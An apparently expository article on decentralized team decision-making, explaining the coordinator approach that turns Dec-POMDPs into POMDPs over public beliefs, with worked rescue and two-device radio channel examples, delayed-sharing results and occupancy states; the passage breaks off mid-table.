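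*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example with a team of two rescuers. A victim is equally likely to be in the room behind the left door or the room behind the right door. Each rescuer gets a private signal that points to the correct door with probability 0.8, then enters one door. The team scores 10 if both rescuers reach the victim, −10 if both enter the empty room and −20 if they split up.

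Each rescuer has four possible prescriptions: enter left, enter right, follow the signal, or go against it. If both choose at the same moment with no public information, the best of the 16 pairs of prescriptions is for both to enter the same door regardless of their signals, which gives an expected score of 0. If both followed their signals, the expected score would be −0.4, because they would enter different doors about a third of the time.

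### Stage 2: show that the coordinator faces a POMDP

A POMDP needs a hidden state, actions, observations and a reward. The coordinator's problem has all four:

| Ordinary POMDP | Coordinator's problem |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | The state of the world together with every agent's current observation and private memory, $x=(s,o,m)$ |
| Action | One prescription for each agent, $\gamma=(\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_n)$ |
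| Observation | The data that the agents have just added to the shared memory, $z$ |
| Reward | The team's reward for the actions that the prescriptions produce, $R(s,\gamma(o,m))$ |

A POMDP also requires that the next hidden state and observation depend on the past only through the current hidden state and action. This holds here. The prescriptions and the private information in $x$ determine every agent's action. Those actions and the current state determine the next state, apart from fresh noise, and the sharing rule determines which data become public and which stay private.

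The agents no longer count as decision makers in this version of the problem. The coordinator cannot see their private information, just as a lone agent cannot see the tiger's position. In a team, no agent can use the single-agent belief update, because none of them knows the joint action. The coordinator may not know the joint action either, but it can still update its belief because it knows the prescriptions, which are its own actions.

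### Stage 3: write down the public belief and the dynamic program

A lone agent in a POMDP can replace its history with a belief, and so can the coordinator. Its belief is the *public belief*, a probability distribution over the state and all the private information, given the shared memory and the prescriptions so far:

$$\beta_t(x)=P(x_t=x\mid c_t,\gamma_0,\dots,\gamma_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the coordinator issues prescriptions $\gamma$ and then sees new public data $z$. Let $\zeta(x,\gamma)$ be the data that would have become public if the hidden state had been $x$. The new public belief is

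$$\beta'(x')=\frac{\sum_x P(x'\mid x,\gamma)\,\mathbf 1[\zeta(x,\gamma)=z]\,\beta(x)}{\sum_x \mathbf 1[\zeta(x,\gamma)=z]\,\beta(x)}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The coordinator therefore rules out every hidden state that would have produced different public data, rescales the probabilities of the remaining states to sum to one, and moves the resulting distribution forward one step.

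To see this at work, suppose the first rescuer enters a door in full view of the second, who then chooses. The coordinator's prescription for the first rescuer is to follow the signal, and the rescuer enters the left door:

| Victim | First signal | Second signal | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Left | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Left | Left | Right | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Left | Right | Left | 0.08 | 0 |
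| Left | Right | Right | 0.02 | 0 |
| Right | Left | Left | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Right | Left | Right | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Right | Right | Left | 0.08 | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | 0.32 | 0 |

A rescuer with a right-hand signal would have gone right, so the coordinator strikes out the four rows with that signal and doubles the probabilities of the others. The public probability that the victim is on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

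The dynamic program has the same form as a lone agent's, with prescriptions in place of actions:

$$V_t(\beta)=\max_{\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_n}\Big[\sum_x\beta(x)\,R(s,\gamma(o,m))+\sum_z P(z\mid\beta,\gamma)\,V_{t+1}(\beta')\Big].$$

The value after the last step is zero. In the rescue problem, the coordinator starts with the second rescuer's choice. Once the first has followed a signal and gone left, the second rescuer's four prescriptions have these expected scores:

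| Prescription for the second rescuer | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Enter left | 6 |
| Follow own signal | −0.4 |
| Go against own signal | −13.6 |
| Enter right | −20 |

The second rescuer's best choice is to join the first, and the same holds on the right. The coordinator then goes back to the first rescuer's choice. Following the signal scores 6 whichever door it points to. Always entering the same door reveals nothing and scores at most 0, and going against the signal scores −6. The best plan is therefore for the first rescuer to follow the signal and the second to join the first.

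According to Garrido-Merchán, a planner who saw both signals would also average 6. The second rescuer's signal doesn't raise the average because if it agrees with the first, both rescuers go to the same door anyway, and if it disagrees, the victim is equally likely to be behind either door.

The belief update relies on two features of the model. First, the shared memory never loses data. If it did, the coordinator would forget some of its observations, and nobody could calculate the new public belief from the old one. Second, what an agent keeps in its private memory does not depend on the contents of the shared memory. Otherwise the hidden state would have to include the whole shared memory, which grows with every step.

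Nayyar and colleagues also show that the coordinator can use a smaller belief, over only the state and the private memories. An agent's latest observation depends only on the state and noise, so the coordinator can compute the observation's probabilities when needed.

### Stage 4: prove that the two problems are equivalent

Nayyar and colleagues prove that solving the coordinator's problem also solves the team's, because every plan for either problem has a counterpart for the other with the same value.

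Start with any joint policy for the team. The coordinator can copy it by reading the shared memory, filling that information into each agent's policy and issuing what remains as the prescriptions:

$$\gamma_{i,t}=\pi_{i,t}(\cdot,\cdot,c_t).$$

The dots mark the places where the agent will fill in its observation and its private memory.

In the other direction, given any rule for the coordinator, the agents have to act on it without receiving any prescriptions. They can do so because the shared memory never loses data, so an agent who reads it now can reconstruct its contents at every earlier step. The agent can therefore compute the first prescriptions from the first contents, $\gamma_0=\psi_0(c_0)$, use those and the next contents to compute $\gamma_1=\psi_1(c_1,\gamma_0)$, and continue up to the present. It then applies its own current prescription to its private information.

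If we fix the outcome of every chance event, including the starting state and all the noise, the agents' first observations are the same in both problems. The matching plans turn these observations into the same actions, which lead to the same next state, memories and observations. The same argument applies at each later step, so the rewards are also the same. Since this holds for every possible outcome of the chance events, the expected rewards are equal.

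### Stage 5: translate the result back to the agents

The coordinator loses nothing by basing its prescriptions on the public belief alone, as with any POMDP. The equivalence carries this over to the team, which always has an optimal joint policy of the form

$$a_{i,t}=\hat\pi_{i,t}(o_{i,t},m_{i,t},\beta_t).$$

Each agent still uses its private information, but it uses the public belief instead of the shared memory. This matters in long problems because the shared memory keeps growing, while the public belief always covers the same set of possibilities if the private memories stay within a fixed size. If the horizon is infinite, later rewards are discounted, and the model stays the same over time, the agents have an optimal rule based on the public belief and their private information that they can use unchanged at every step.

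### Why the coordinator need not exist

In their 2014 chapter, Nayyar and colleagues write that they invented the coordinator "purely for conceptual clarity". The coordinator calculates using only public information, so every agent can do the same calculations. Each agent works out the public belief and the prescriptions for the whole team, then applies its own prescription to its private information. The agents need no messages beyond those the sharing rule already provides.

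Every agent therefore knows everything the coordinator knows, and usually more. In the rescue problem, suppose the first rescuer has entered the left door and the second has a right-hand signal. To the second rescuer, the victim is now equally likely to be behind either door, but the public belief still gives the left door a probability of 0.8. The second rescuer has to track these two beliefs separately, because updating the public belief on a private signal would make it differ from the first rescuer's version.

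Keeping a separate public belief also ends the growing chain of beliefs about beliefs, which Mahajan (2024) calls an "infinite regress" in *The common-information approach to multiagent teams*. With prescriptions, an agent doesn't have to reconstruct its partner's reasoning, because it knows what its partner will do after each possible observation, even though it doesn't know what its partner has observed.

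This works only if every agent reaches the same result. They need the same model, shared memory and plan, and they must break ties in the same way. When the two rescuers choose at the same moment, sending both left and sending both right are equally good. If one rescuer chose the first plan and the other chose the second, they would split up and score −20, even though neither had miscalculated.

A fixed order of preference avoids this. In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019) draw prescriptions at random. They give all the agents the same random seed before the start so that every agent draws the same prescriptions.

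### What an action reveals

When an action is public, it says something about the private information behind it. Write $p$ for an agent's private information and suppose everyone sees it take action $a$. In the form that Foerster and colleagues use, the update is

$$P(p\mid a)\ \propto\ \mathbf 1[\gamma(p)=a]\;\beta(p).$$

Once everyone has seen the action, the public belief drops every possibility for which the prescription would have given a different one. A likely action removes few possibilities and barely changes the belief, whereas a surprising action removes most of them. Suppose a public report has already made it 90% likely that the victim is on the left, and the first rescuer's prescription is to follow the signal. The rescuer will go left with probability 0.74, which would raise the 90% to about 97%. Going right is less likely and would lower it to about 69%.

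The size and even the direction of the change depend on the whole prescription. Take the original problem again, where the doors start out equally likely, and suppose the first rescuer enters the left door:

| Prescription for the first rescuer | Probability that the victim is on the left |
|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 0.8 |
| Enter left whatever the signal | 0.5 |
| Go against the signal | 0.2 |

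The rescuer takes the same action in all three cases, but what they would have done with the other signal differs. Foerster and colleagues call such alternatives "counterfactual actions" and point out that the next public belief depends on them as well as on the action taken. An onlooker who didn't know the prescription could not tell what the rescuer's choice revealed.

Prescriptions also let the coordinator account for signalling. Each one specifies what an agent would do after every private observation it might have, so the coordinator can judge what the agent's action would signal. The dynamic program then counts both the actions' immediate benefit and how much the resulting public belief will help later.

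The update fails when a member takes an action that the prescription rules out entirely. If the first rescuer was supposed to enter left whatever the signal but enters right instead, every possibility is eliminated and the update divides by zero. Nayyar and colleagues define the update only for public data that have a positive probability, which is enough as long as everyone follows the plan. A team whose members may make mistakes needs another rule for what to believe after one.

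### The designer who observes nothing

An older method, the *designer's approach*, also finds the best joint policy. Witsenhausen developed it in 1973, and Mahajan extended it in a 2008 thesis. A system designer chooses the policies for all the agents, one step at a time, without observing anything that happens. Since the designer doesn't know what the shared memory will contain, each choice has to cover all the possible contents. The coordinator sees the shared memory before choosing, so it only has to choose for the actual contents.

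In the one-shot example, the designer searches through all 256 joint policies, while the coordinator sees the public bit and then searches through 16 pairs of prescriptions. If nothing is ever public, the coordinator must do the same search as the designer.

The two approaches also need different beliefs. If all team members see the same observations and nothing else, the coordinator's belief is an ordinary belief about the state, like a lone agent's. The designer has to keep a joint distribution over the state and every sequence of observations the team might have seen. With two possible observations per step, there are over a million such sequences after 20 steps.

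### Why one agent at a time is not enough

Control theorists also study teams by fixing every agent's policy but one and asking what the remaining agent needs to know. If the answer is the same whatever policies the others follow, it also holds for the best joint policy. This method often shows that an agent can safely forget some of its private information. Mahajan and Mannan, like Nayyar and colleagues, recommend using it first so that the coordinator has a smaller problem to solve.

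But it can't show that the public belief can adequately replace the shared memory. Suppose one rescuer's policy chooses a door based on the tenth item in the shared memory, even though that item has nothing to do with where the victim is. The other rescuer has to look up the item too, or they may choose different doors. As long as either rescuer's policy is fixed in this way, the other needs the full shared memory. The coordinator can change both policies together so that neither rescuer needs the tenth item.

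### The cost of searching over functions

The coordinator's dynamic program looks like a lone agent's, but each step is much harder. A lone agent compares actions, while the coordinator compares functions. An agent with $A$ actions and $K$ possible pieces of private information has $A^K$ prescriptions, and the coordinator has to consider every combination across the team. Garrido-Merchán counts them for three small teams:

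| Agents | Actions each | Private possibilities each | Prescriptions per agent | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 81 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 65,536 | about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

These are the choices for one public belief at one step. The second row matches the third step of Dec-Tiger, where each agent has heard two noises. The next step has about 43 million combinations, and the step after that has about 2 × 10¹⁵.

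A cleverer rewriting probably can't remove this growth. For the horizons that Bernstein and colleagues considered, planning for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete and planning for a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete. An efficient way to turn every Dec-POMDP into a POMDP of similar size would make Dec-POMDP planning no harder than POMDP planning, which Garrido-Merchán notes is possible only if PSPACE and NEXP are the same class. The coordinator's POMDP is consistent with this because its list of actions can be exponentially long.

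Charalambous, Guvercin and Djouadi (2026), in *Private and Common Information States in Decentralized Parallel Dynamic Programming*, treat the search over functions as a defect. They want dynamic programs for teams to work as they do for a single agent, with a choice among actions at each step and beliefs that depend on past actions but not on the policies that produced them. For teams that share information after a delay, they give each agent its own dynamic program and two beliefs, one based on everything the agent knows and one based on only the shared information.

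Their method searches over actions instead of functions, but it guarantees only a person-by-person optimal plan. It still requires prescriptions, since an agent needs to know the other agents' prescriptions to update its first belief.

Mahajan and Mannan had already argued that a team has to choose between these two drawbacks. A single dynamic program can find the best policies for everyone only if every agent can run it, so it can use only public information. If it chose actions directly, the agents would ignore their private information, so it has to choose functions from private information to actions. The alternative is a separate dynamic program for each agent, which assumes that the others' policies are fixed and so leads only to a person-by-person optimum.

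When the agents share nothing, a case Nayyar and colleagues cover, the coordinator's dynamic program still finds the best joint policy, although the coordinator is then no better off than the designer. Charalambous and colleagues also object that the method "fails" in this case, which is too strong. The method helps most when each agent has little private information. Garrido-Merchán writes that in practice this means someone has designed the system so that most observations are public.

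## A worked example: two devices sharing one radio channel

Mahajan and Mannan apply the coordinator's method to two devices that send packets over the same radio channel. Each device can store one packet. At each step, a new packet reaches each device with probability 0.3, and a device that is full drops it. The channel is either idle or busy with other traffic, and it stays in its current state at each step with probability 0.75.

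A transmission succeeds only if exactly one device sends and the channel is idle. The sender then removes the packet from its buffer, which a new arrival may refill before the next step. If both send, or if the channel is busy, the packets stay where they are. The team earns $r$ for a success and pays $c$ for each attempt, so its reward at each step is

$$r\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{exactly one device sends and the channel is idle}]-c\cdot(\text{number of attempts}).$$

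Each device sees its own buffer but not the other's. After every step, both learn which devices sent, but they learn whether the channel was idle only if at least one sent. The horizon is infinite, with a discount factor $\delta=0.9$, so a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much.

### Step 1: forget the old buffer contents

A device's private information includes everything its buffer has ever held, so it grows with time. For the coordinator to use one rule over an infinite horizon, this information must have a fixed size. So the first step is to show that a device needs only the current contents of its buffer.

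If device 2's policy is fixed, device 1's best response depends on its own current buffer, the odds that the channel is idle, and whatever it can infer about device 2's buffer, past and present, since device 2's policy may depend on all of it. Device 1's old buffer contents would matter only if they helped with that inference, and they don't. Packets arrive at the two devices independently, and one device can affect the other's buffer only by sending, which is public. Given the public record, the two buffer histories are therefore independent:

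$$P(\text{history}_1,\text{history}_2\mid\text{public record})=P(\text{history}_1\mid\text{public record})\,P(\text{history}_2\mid\text{public record}).$$

This holds whatever policy device 2 follows, and the same argument works with the devices swapped. In practice, a device doesn't need to track how long its packet has been waiting.

Mahajan (2013) proves this in *Optimal Decentralized Control of Coupled Subsystems With Control Sharing* for any number of agents whose local states affect each other only through public actions and a shared state that everyone sees. The proof depends on the agents seeing each other's actions. Here the signals go into the public record and simplify the problem, whereas signalling usually makes team problems harder.

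### Step 2: reduce each prescription to one bit

The only information that remains private is whether each device's buffer is full. A prescription has to give an action for both full and empty buffers, but a device with an empty buffer has nothing to send. The coordinator therefore chooses one bit $d_i$ for each device, where 1 means "send if you have a packet" and 0 means "stay silent". This leaves four pairs of bits to compare.

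Without Step 1, the coordinator would have far more pairs of prescriptions to consider. Suppose both buffers were known to be empty and the devices then stayed silent for ten steps. A full device's packet could have arrived at any of those steps, and a prescription could treat each case differently. Each device would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible prescriptions, making over a million pairs.

### Step 3: update three probabilities

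The public belief covers two buffers and a channel, which can be in eight joint states. Because the three are independent given the public record, the coordinator needs only three numbers:

- $f_1$, the probability that device 1 is full
- $f_2$, the probability that device 2 is full
- $q$, the probability that the channel is busy

The saving grows with the size of the team. For 20 such devices, a joint distribution over the buffers would need more than a million numbers instead of 20.

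If nothing new comes to light, the probabilities drift as follows:

$$f^+=f+0.3\,(1-f),\qquad q^+=0.75\,q+0.25\,(1-q).$$

Suppose device 2 sent successfully two steps ago and device 1 sent successfully last step. Device 1's buffer has had one chance to refill, so $f_1=0.3$. Device 2's has had two, so $f_2=0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.51$. The channel was idle a step ago, so $q=0.25$.

Now suppose nobody sends. The channel probability drifts to 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. What the silence reveals about the buffers depends on the prescriptions:

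| Who was to send if full | New $f_1$ | New $f_2$ | New $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.51 | 0.657 | 0.375 |
| Device 1 | 0.3 | 0.657 | 0.375 |
| Device 2 | 0.51 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.375 |

A device that was supposed to send but stayed silent must have been empty, so it can be full now only if a packet has just arrived. If a device was supposed to stay silent, its silence doesn't show whether it was full, and it has had one more chance to fill up.

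Suppose instead that both devices were to send and both did. The chance of this collision was 0.3 × 0.51, or about 15%. Both devices must have been full, and they still are because neither got its packet through, so $f_1=f_2=1$. The attempts also revealed the channel's state. If it was idle, $q$ is now 0.25, and if it was busy, $q$ is 0.75.

### Step 4: compare four options

At each public belief, the dynamic program takes the best of the four pairs of prescriptions:

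$$V(f_1,f_2,q)=\max\{Q_{00},\,Q_{10},\,Q_{01},\,Q_{11}\}.$$

The subscripts are the bits $d_1$ and $d_2$. If both stay silent, nothing is earned and the belief drifts, so $Q_{00}=\delta V(f_1^+,f_2^+,q^+)$. If only device 2 may send, the value is

$$\begin{aligned}Q_{01}={}&f_2(1-q)\,r-f_2\,c\\&+\delta\big[(1-f_2)\,V(f_1^+,0.3,q^+)+f_2(1-q)\,V(f_1^+,0.3,0.25)+f_2\,q\,V(f_1^+,1,0.75)\big].\end{aligned}$$

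For the same belief, (0.3, 0.51, 0.25), with $r=1$ and $c=0.4$, the first line gives an immediate reward of 0.1785. Device 2 has a packet with probability 0.51 and then finds the channel idle with probability 0.75, so successful transmissions add 0.51 × 0.75 = 0.3825 on average. Each attempt reduces the reward by $c$ whether or not it succeeds, which subtracts 0.51 × 0.4 = 0.204 on average.

The bracket covers the three things that can happen next:

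1. With probability 0.49, device 2 is empty and stays silent. The new belief is (0.51, 0.3, 0.375).
2. With probability 0.3825, it sends and succeeds. Its buffer has one chance to refill and everyone knows the channel was idle, so the belief becomes (0.51, 0.3, 0.25).
3. With probability 0.1275, it sends and finds the channel busy. Everyone now knows that it is full, and the belief becomes (0.51, 1, 0.75).

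In all three cases device 1 was to stay silent, so its probability drifts from 0.3 to 0.51.

The other options have lower immediate values. Letting device 1 send is worth 0.105, and letting both send is worth 0.054, because a collision uses two attempts and delivers nothing. A full comparison must also include the values of the beliefs that might follow.

The team can reach only some of the continuum of possible beliefs. A buffer probability is either 1 or one of 0.3, 0.51, 0.657 and so on, depending on how long ago the buffer was last known to be empty. The channel probability likewise depends only on what the devices last saw and how long ago. *Finite state approximation for a class of POMDPs* (Mannan, 2014) caps these elapsed times at a large number, which leaves a finite list of beliefs. A computer can then start from a guess for every value and apply the equation repeatedly until the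 values settle.

### The best rules as sending grows dearer

Mahajan and Mannan solved the program for five values of $c$. For $c$ from 0.2 to 0.5, the devices normally take turns. The one more likely to be full may send, and the other stays silent. If they are equally likely to be full, either may send, as long as both know which one will. The rules differ mainly in what happens after an attempt finds the channel busy. The device that tried is then certainly full, and the channel is still busy with probability 0.75.

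| Cost $c$ | After finding the channel busy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | The same device tries again at once |
| 0.2 | The other device may try first |
| 0.3 | Both wait one step |
| 0.4 | Both wait two steps |
| 0.5 | Both wait three steps |

For $c=0.3$ and $c=0.4$, a simple calculation gives the same answer. The chance that the channel is idle is 0.25 one step after a busy step, 0.375 after two steps, and about 0.44 after three. An attempt therefore becomes worthwhile at the second step with $c=0.3$ and at the third with $c=0.4$.

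That calculation fails for $c=0.5$. The chance that the channel is idle rises towards one half but never reaches it, so an attempt always has an expected loss. Yet after three steps of waiting, the full device should send anyway, at an expected loss of about 0.03, because sending reveals whether the channel is idle. If it is, it will probably be idle at the next step too, when an attempt has a sizeable expected gain.

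The rule for $c=0.2$ looks odd, but following it makes little difference to the long-run value. Suppose device 1 has just found the channel busy and device 2 is full with probability 0.51. Letting device 2 try first is worth about 1.658 in the long run, waiting 1.656, and having device 1 retry 1.644. Mannan remarks that we might have guessed the rule of taking turns, but that we need the dynamic program to find how long to wait and how best to act before the wait ends.

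The published rule for $c=0.1$ also has both devices send when both are probably empty, which seems to be a mistake. In the first version of the paper, the formula for $Q_{11}$ treats both buffers as full after any attempt on a busy channel, even if only one device sent, so it overvalues sending together. The journal version of Mahajan and Mannan corrects the formula but gives only the rule for $c=0.4$, while Mannan prints the corrected formula beside the original five rules. The rule for $c=0.1$ doesn't match the corrected formula. Starting from (0.3, 0.51, 0.25), the published rule has a value of about 2.58, whereas taking turns and retrying after a busy channel has a value of about 2.64. The error doesn't affect the other four rules, because they never have both devices send, even with that option overvalued.

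Sending together can still be right if attempts carry no penalty ($c=0$). Mahajan (2010), in *Optimal transmission policies for two-user multiple access broadcast using dynamic team theory*, solves this case for a channel that is always idle. If the probability that a packet arrives is above about 0.347, the devices should take turns. Below that, both should send whenever they can. After a collision, they send the two packets one after the other, then resume sending whenever they can. With an arrival probability of 0.3, this policy delivers 0.520 packets per step, compared with 0.510 for taking turns.

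Hluchyj and Gallager found this policy in 1981 without team theory. Mahajan (2010) recalls in *An explicit solution of a two user dynamic team* that they thought the theory's value for such problems "does not go much beyond a conceptual level". Ooi and Wornell later calculated what the devices could achieve if they shared their buffer contents after a delay, and so showed that no policy could do better than Hluchyj and Gallager's. The coordinator's dynamic program yields both the policy and the proof that it is optimal.

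### If the arrivals are correlated

All of this depends on packets arriving at the two devices independently. Suppose instead that both devices report on the same events, so their packets tend to arrive together. Each still gets a packet with probability 0.3, but now both get one with probability 0.2, and each gets one alone with probability 0.1.

Suppose both buffers were known to be empty two steps ago, neither device has sent since, and device 1 is now full. If its packet arrived at the first step, device 2 is full with probability 0.77. If it arrived at the second, the probability is 0.71, because device 1 also observed no arrival at the first step, which makes an early arrival at device 2 less likely. With independent arrivals, the probability would be 0.51 in both cases.

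Device 1's buffer is full either way, but it can now infer something about its partner from the age of its packet, so Step 1 fails. The devices may have to remember their old buffer contents, and their private information grows without limit. The coordinator can still plan over a finite horizon, using prescriptions that cover whole buffer histories. Mahajan and Mannan conclude that they can no longer identify a dynamic program for the infinite horizon. The three-number belief also fails, because separate probabilities for the two buffers don't determine how likely both are to be full at once.

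## How the sharing rule changes the coordinator's problem

The two radio devices publish their actions and keep their buffer contents private. Other teams share more than this, or less, or share it later. The coordinator's method works for all of them, but the sharing rule determines how much stays private, and therefore how many prescriptions the coordinator has to compare and how large its belief becomes. Nayyar and colleagues work through the main cases:

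| What the agents share | Public | Private to each agent | What the coordinator's belief covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, at once | All observations and actions | Nothing | The state |
| Everything, $k$ steps late | Observations and actions at least $k$ steps old | Its own more recent ones | The state and everyone's recent observations and actions |
| Everything, every $k$ steps | All observations and actions up to the last exchange | Its own since then | The state and everything since the last exchange |
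| Actions only | All past actions | All its own observations | The state and everyone's full observation history |
| Nothing | Only the plan | All its own observations and actions | The state and everyone's full history |

In the first case, the members have no private information, so a prescription is just an action. The coordinator then faces the same problem as a lone agent who sees every observation and chooses the joint action. The formal model for this fully communicating team is the multiagent POMDP, or MPOMDP.

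### What each step of delay costs

Under a delay of $k$ steps, an agent's private information is its last $k$ observations, including the current one, and its last $k-1$ actions. The actions add no further cases because the agent can recompute them, as in the earlier count of policies.

Suppose each agent has two actions and two possible observations per step. It then has $2^k$ possible private histories, and a prescription picks one of two actions for each, so there are $2^{2^k}$ prescriptions:

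| Delay | Private histories | Prescriptions per agent | Pairs for two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | about 4.3 billion |

Each extra step of delay squares the number of prescriptions. Recomputing past actions, instead of treating them as separate inputs, keeps that number much smaller. If they were inputs, an agent with a delay of four would have $2^{128}$ prescriptions, nearly all of which would differ only in cases that can't happen.

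The delays may also differ between agents. If one agent's data take one step to reach the public record and the other's take three, the coordinator compares 4 × 256 = 1,024 pairs.

With periodic sharing, private information builds up until the next exchange makes it public. If the agents exchange everything every four steps, the number of prescriptions per agent goes from 4 to 16, 256 and 65,536, then drops back to 4. Under a constant delay of four steps, it reaches 65,536 and stays there. The public record is also never further behind with periodic sharing than under the constant delay.

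Nayyar and colleagues note that an earlier dynamic program for periodic sharing ran only when the agents exchanged information, and chose all the prescriptions for the coming period at once. With a period of four, there are about a billion combinations per agent. Their own program chooses one step's prescriptions at a time. This saves work when different early prescriptions lead to the same belief, because the planner then has to plan onwards from that belief only once. Otherwise it doesn't shorten an exhaustive search, since nothing becomes public between exchanges and the coordinator learns nothing that would rule out any combination.

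### A conjecture about delayed sharing

Witsenhausen proposed the delayed-sharing model in 1971 as a link between teams that share everything and teams that share nothing. In the same paper he asserted, without proof, that agents could replace the whole public record with a belief about one past state. In the notation used here, he claimed that there is always an optimal joint policy of the form

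$$a_{i,t}=\pi_{i,t}\big(p_{i,t},\,P(s_{t-k+1}\mid c_t)\big),$$

where $p_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s private information, $c_t$ is the public record, and $s_{t-k+1}$ is the state that resulted from the latest public actions. The idea is attractive because this belief does not depend on the agents' policies. The record contains every action that led to that state, so nobody needs to know why the agents took them.

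In 1978 Varaiya and Walrand proved the conjecture for a delay of one step and refuted it for longer delays. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (Malikopoulos, 2021) revisits their counterexample, which has two agents, three steps, a two-step delay and a Gaussian starting state.

A small rescue problem also breaks the conjecture. A victim is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door, and the delay is two steps:

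1. A scout and a medic each take a reading. The scout's reading is always correct, and the medic's is correct with probability 0.8.
2. The medic enters a door, out of the scout's sight. The team scores 10 if the victim is there.
3. The scout enters a door. The team scores another 10 if it is the one the medic chose.

The medic should follow the reading, which earns 8 on average. By the third step, both readings are public, so the scout can look up the medic's reading and go to the same door. The plan is worth 18.

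Under Witsenhausen's rule, the scout may keep only a belief about where the victim was before the medic moved. The scout's own reading already determines that belief, so the medic's reading does not change it, and the scout loses the medic's reading. The scout's best option is to go to the victim's door and hope that the medic's reading was correct, which lowers the total to 16. If the medic always enters the left door instead, the scout can be sure of joining the medic, but the total is only 15.

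The medic's old reading is no longer evidence about the victim, but it still shows what the medic did. An agent needs such information as long as some recent actions are not yet public. The conjecture holds for a delay of one step because everyone then knows all the earlier actions, and the only private information is each agent's current observation, whose probabilities follow from the state.

### The correct result for longer delays

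In 1979, Kurtaran proposed a different formula for longer delays but proved it only for the last step. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, in *A Structural Result for Delayed Sharing Information Structures* (2010), call the rest of his argument incomplete and say they could neither finish the proof nor find a counterexample. They proved instead, nearly forty years after the original conjecture, that the agents can replace the public record with the public belief. In the rescue problem, the coordinator told the medic to follow the reading and now sees that the reading was "right", so the public belief assigns probability 1 to the medic being behind the right-hand door.

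Unlike Witsenhausen's belief, this one depends on the prescriptions the team has used. *Optimal Control Strategies in Delayed Sharing Information Structures* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2011) shows that the dependence doesn't last long. The paper's second version keeps Witsenhausen's belief and adds the prescriptions from the last $k-1$ steps, filling in any inputs that have since become public. For the scout, "follow your reading" becomes "enter the right-hand door" once the reading is public. Witsenhausen's version lacks this information. Once the resulting actions are public, the team can forget the prescriptions behind them. The paper calls this *delayed separation*.

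Longer delays also make other methods harder to apply. Control theorists can treat some teams with a one-step delay as static teams, but Telsang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that extending this to arbitrary delays "remains a challenge". They attribute the difficulty in particular to Varaiya and Walrand's counterexample.

Malikopoulos claims to avoid the search over functions with a dynamic program that compares actions and uses beliefs that do not depend on the policies. This is hard to reconcile with the complexity results. A delay longer than the horizon amounts to no sharing, so the program would also have to handle teams that share nothing. Since a finite team has only exponentially many joint histories, comparing actions history by history would then solve any finite-horizon Dec-POMDP in exponential time, which the NEXP-completeness result makes very unlikely.

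### Sharing only actions

Agents can often see each other's actions without any special arrangement, as the radio devices do. Mahajan gives another example from mobile phone networks. A phone can detect which cell it is in and register with the network, but registering uses resources. When a call arrives, the operator searches the cells in some order, and the search uses more resources the later it reaches the right cell. As with the radio devices, inaction is informative, because the operator learns something about the phone's location even when the phone doesn't register.

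In general, though, publishing actions does little to limit what stays private. Each agent's observations all remain private, so if each step has two possible observations, the number of possible private histories doubles every step. After ten observations, an agent has 1,024 possible histories and, with two actions available, $2^{1024}$ possible prescriptions.

If actions are continuous, agents can encode their observations in them. For example, an agent that wants to set a valve to 5.3 could choose 5.300427 instead to tell its partners that its last reading was 427. Mahajan describes work from the 1970s that used this trick to turn shared actions into shared observations with a one-step delay, at an arbitrarily small loss. The resulting policies are not continuous, and the partners have to see the setting exactly, since a tiny error would garble the message. If there are only finitely many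 actions, such as "send" and "stay silent", there are no spare digits to carry the message.

### Sharing nothing

When nothing becomes public, the coordinator never receives an observation. It can still calculate how likely each situation is under the prescriptions it has issued. This calculation gives the *occupancy state*, a probability distribution over the state of the world and the histories of all the agents. If prescriptions are deterministic, observation histories are enough, and

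$$\eta_t(s,\bar o)=P(s_t=s,\ \bar o_t=\bar o\mid b_0,\gamma_0,\dots,\gamma_{t-1}),$$

where $\bar o$ contains everything that every agent has observed.

When there is no public data, the coordinator's public belief is the occupancy state. A single agent's belief describes what is likely given what that agent has seen, while the occupancy state covers everything that might have happened to the team. *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs* (2023) combines occupancy states with public observations, so one framework applies whether or not the team shares any information.

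Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, describe the planner's task as a Markov decision process whose states are occupancy states. After prescriptions $\gamma$, the next occupancy state is

$$\eta'(s',(\bar o,o'))=\sum_s P(s',o'\mid s,\gamma(\bar o))\,\eta(s,\bar o).$$

There is nothing random about this update. The planner therefore doesn't need to average over what it might observe next, and the dynamic program is

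$$V_t(\eta)=\max_\gamma\Big[\sum_{s,\bar o}\eta(s,\bar o)\,R(s,\gamma(\bar o))+V_{t+1}(\eta')\Big].$$

This is exact because the next reward and the next occupancy state depend on the past only through the current occupancy state, so the planner can ignore how the team reached it. *Sufficient Plan-Time Statistics for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, 2013) proved this for the distribution defined above, and Dibangoye and colleagues found a similar statistic at the same time. An agent that is acting still has to consult its own history, because the occupancy state contains no information about what that agent saw.

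The drawback is that the occupancy state can become very large. In Dec-Tiger, it starts with two numbers, one for each side the tiger may be on. Each step multiplies the number of joint histories by four, so the occupancy state has 8 numbers after one step, 2,048 after five and over two million after ten.

Its benefit depends on how many past plans lead to the same occupancy state, since the planner can treat those plans alike from then on. Oliehoek counted them for several benchmark problems:

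| Problem | Steps taken | Past joint policies | Distinct occupancy states |
|---|---|---|---|
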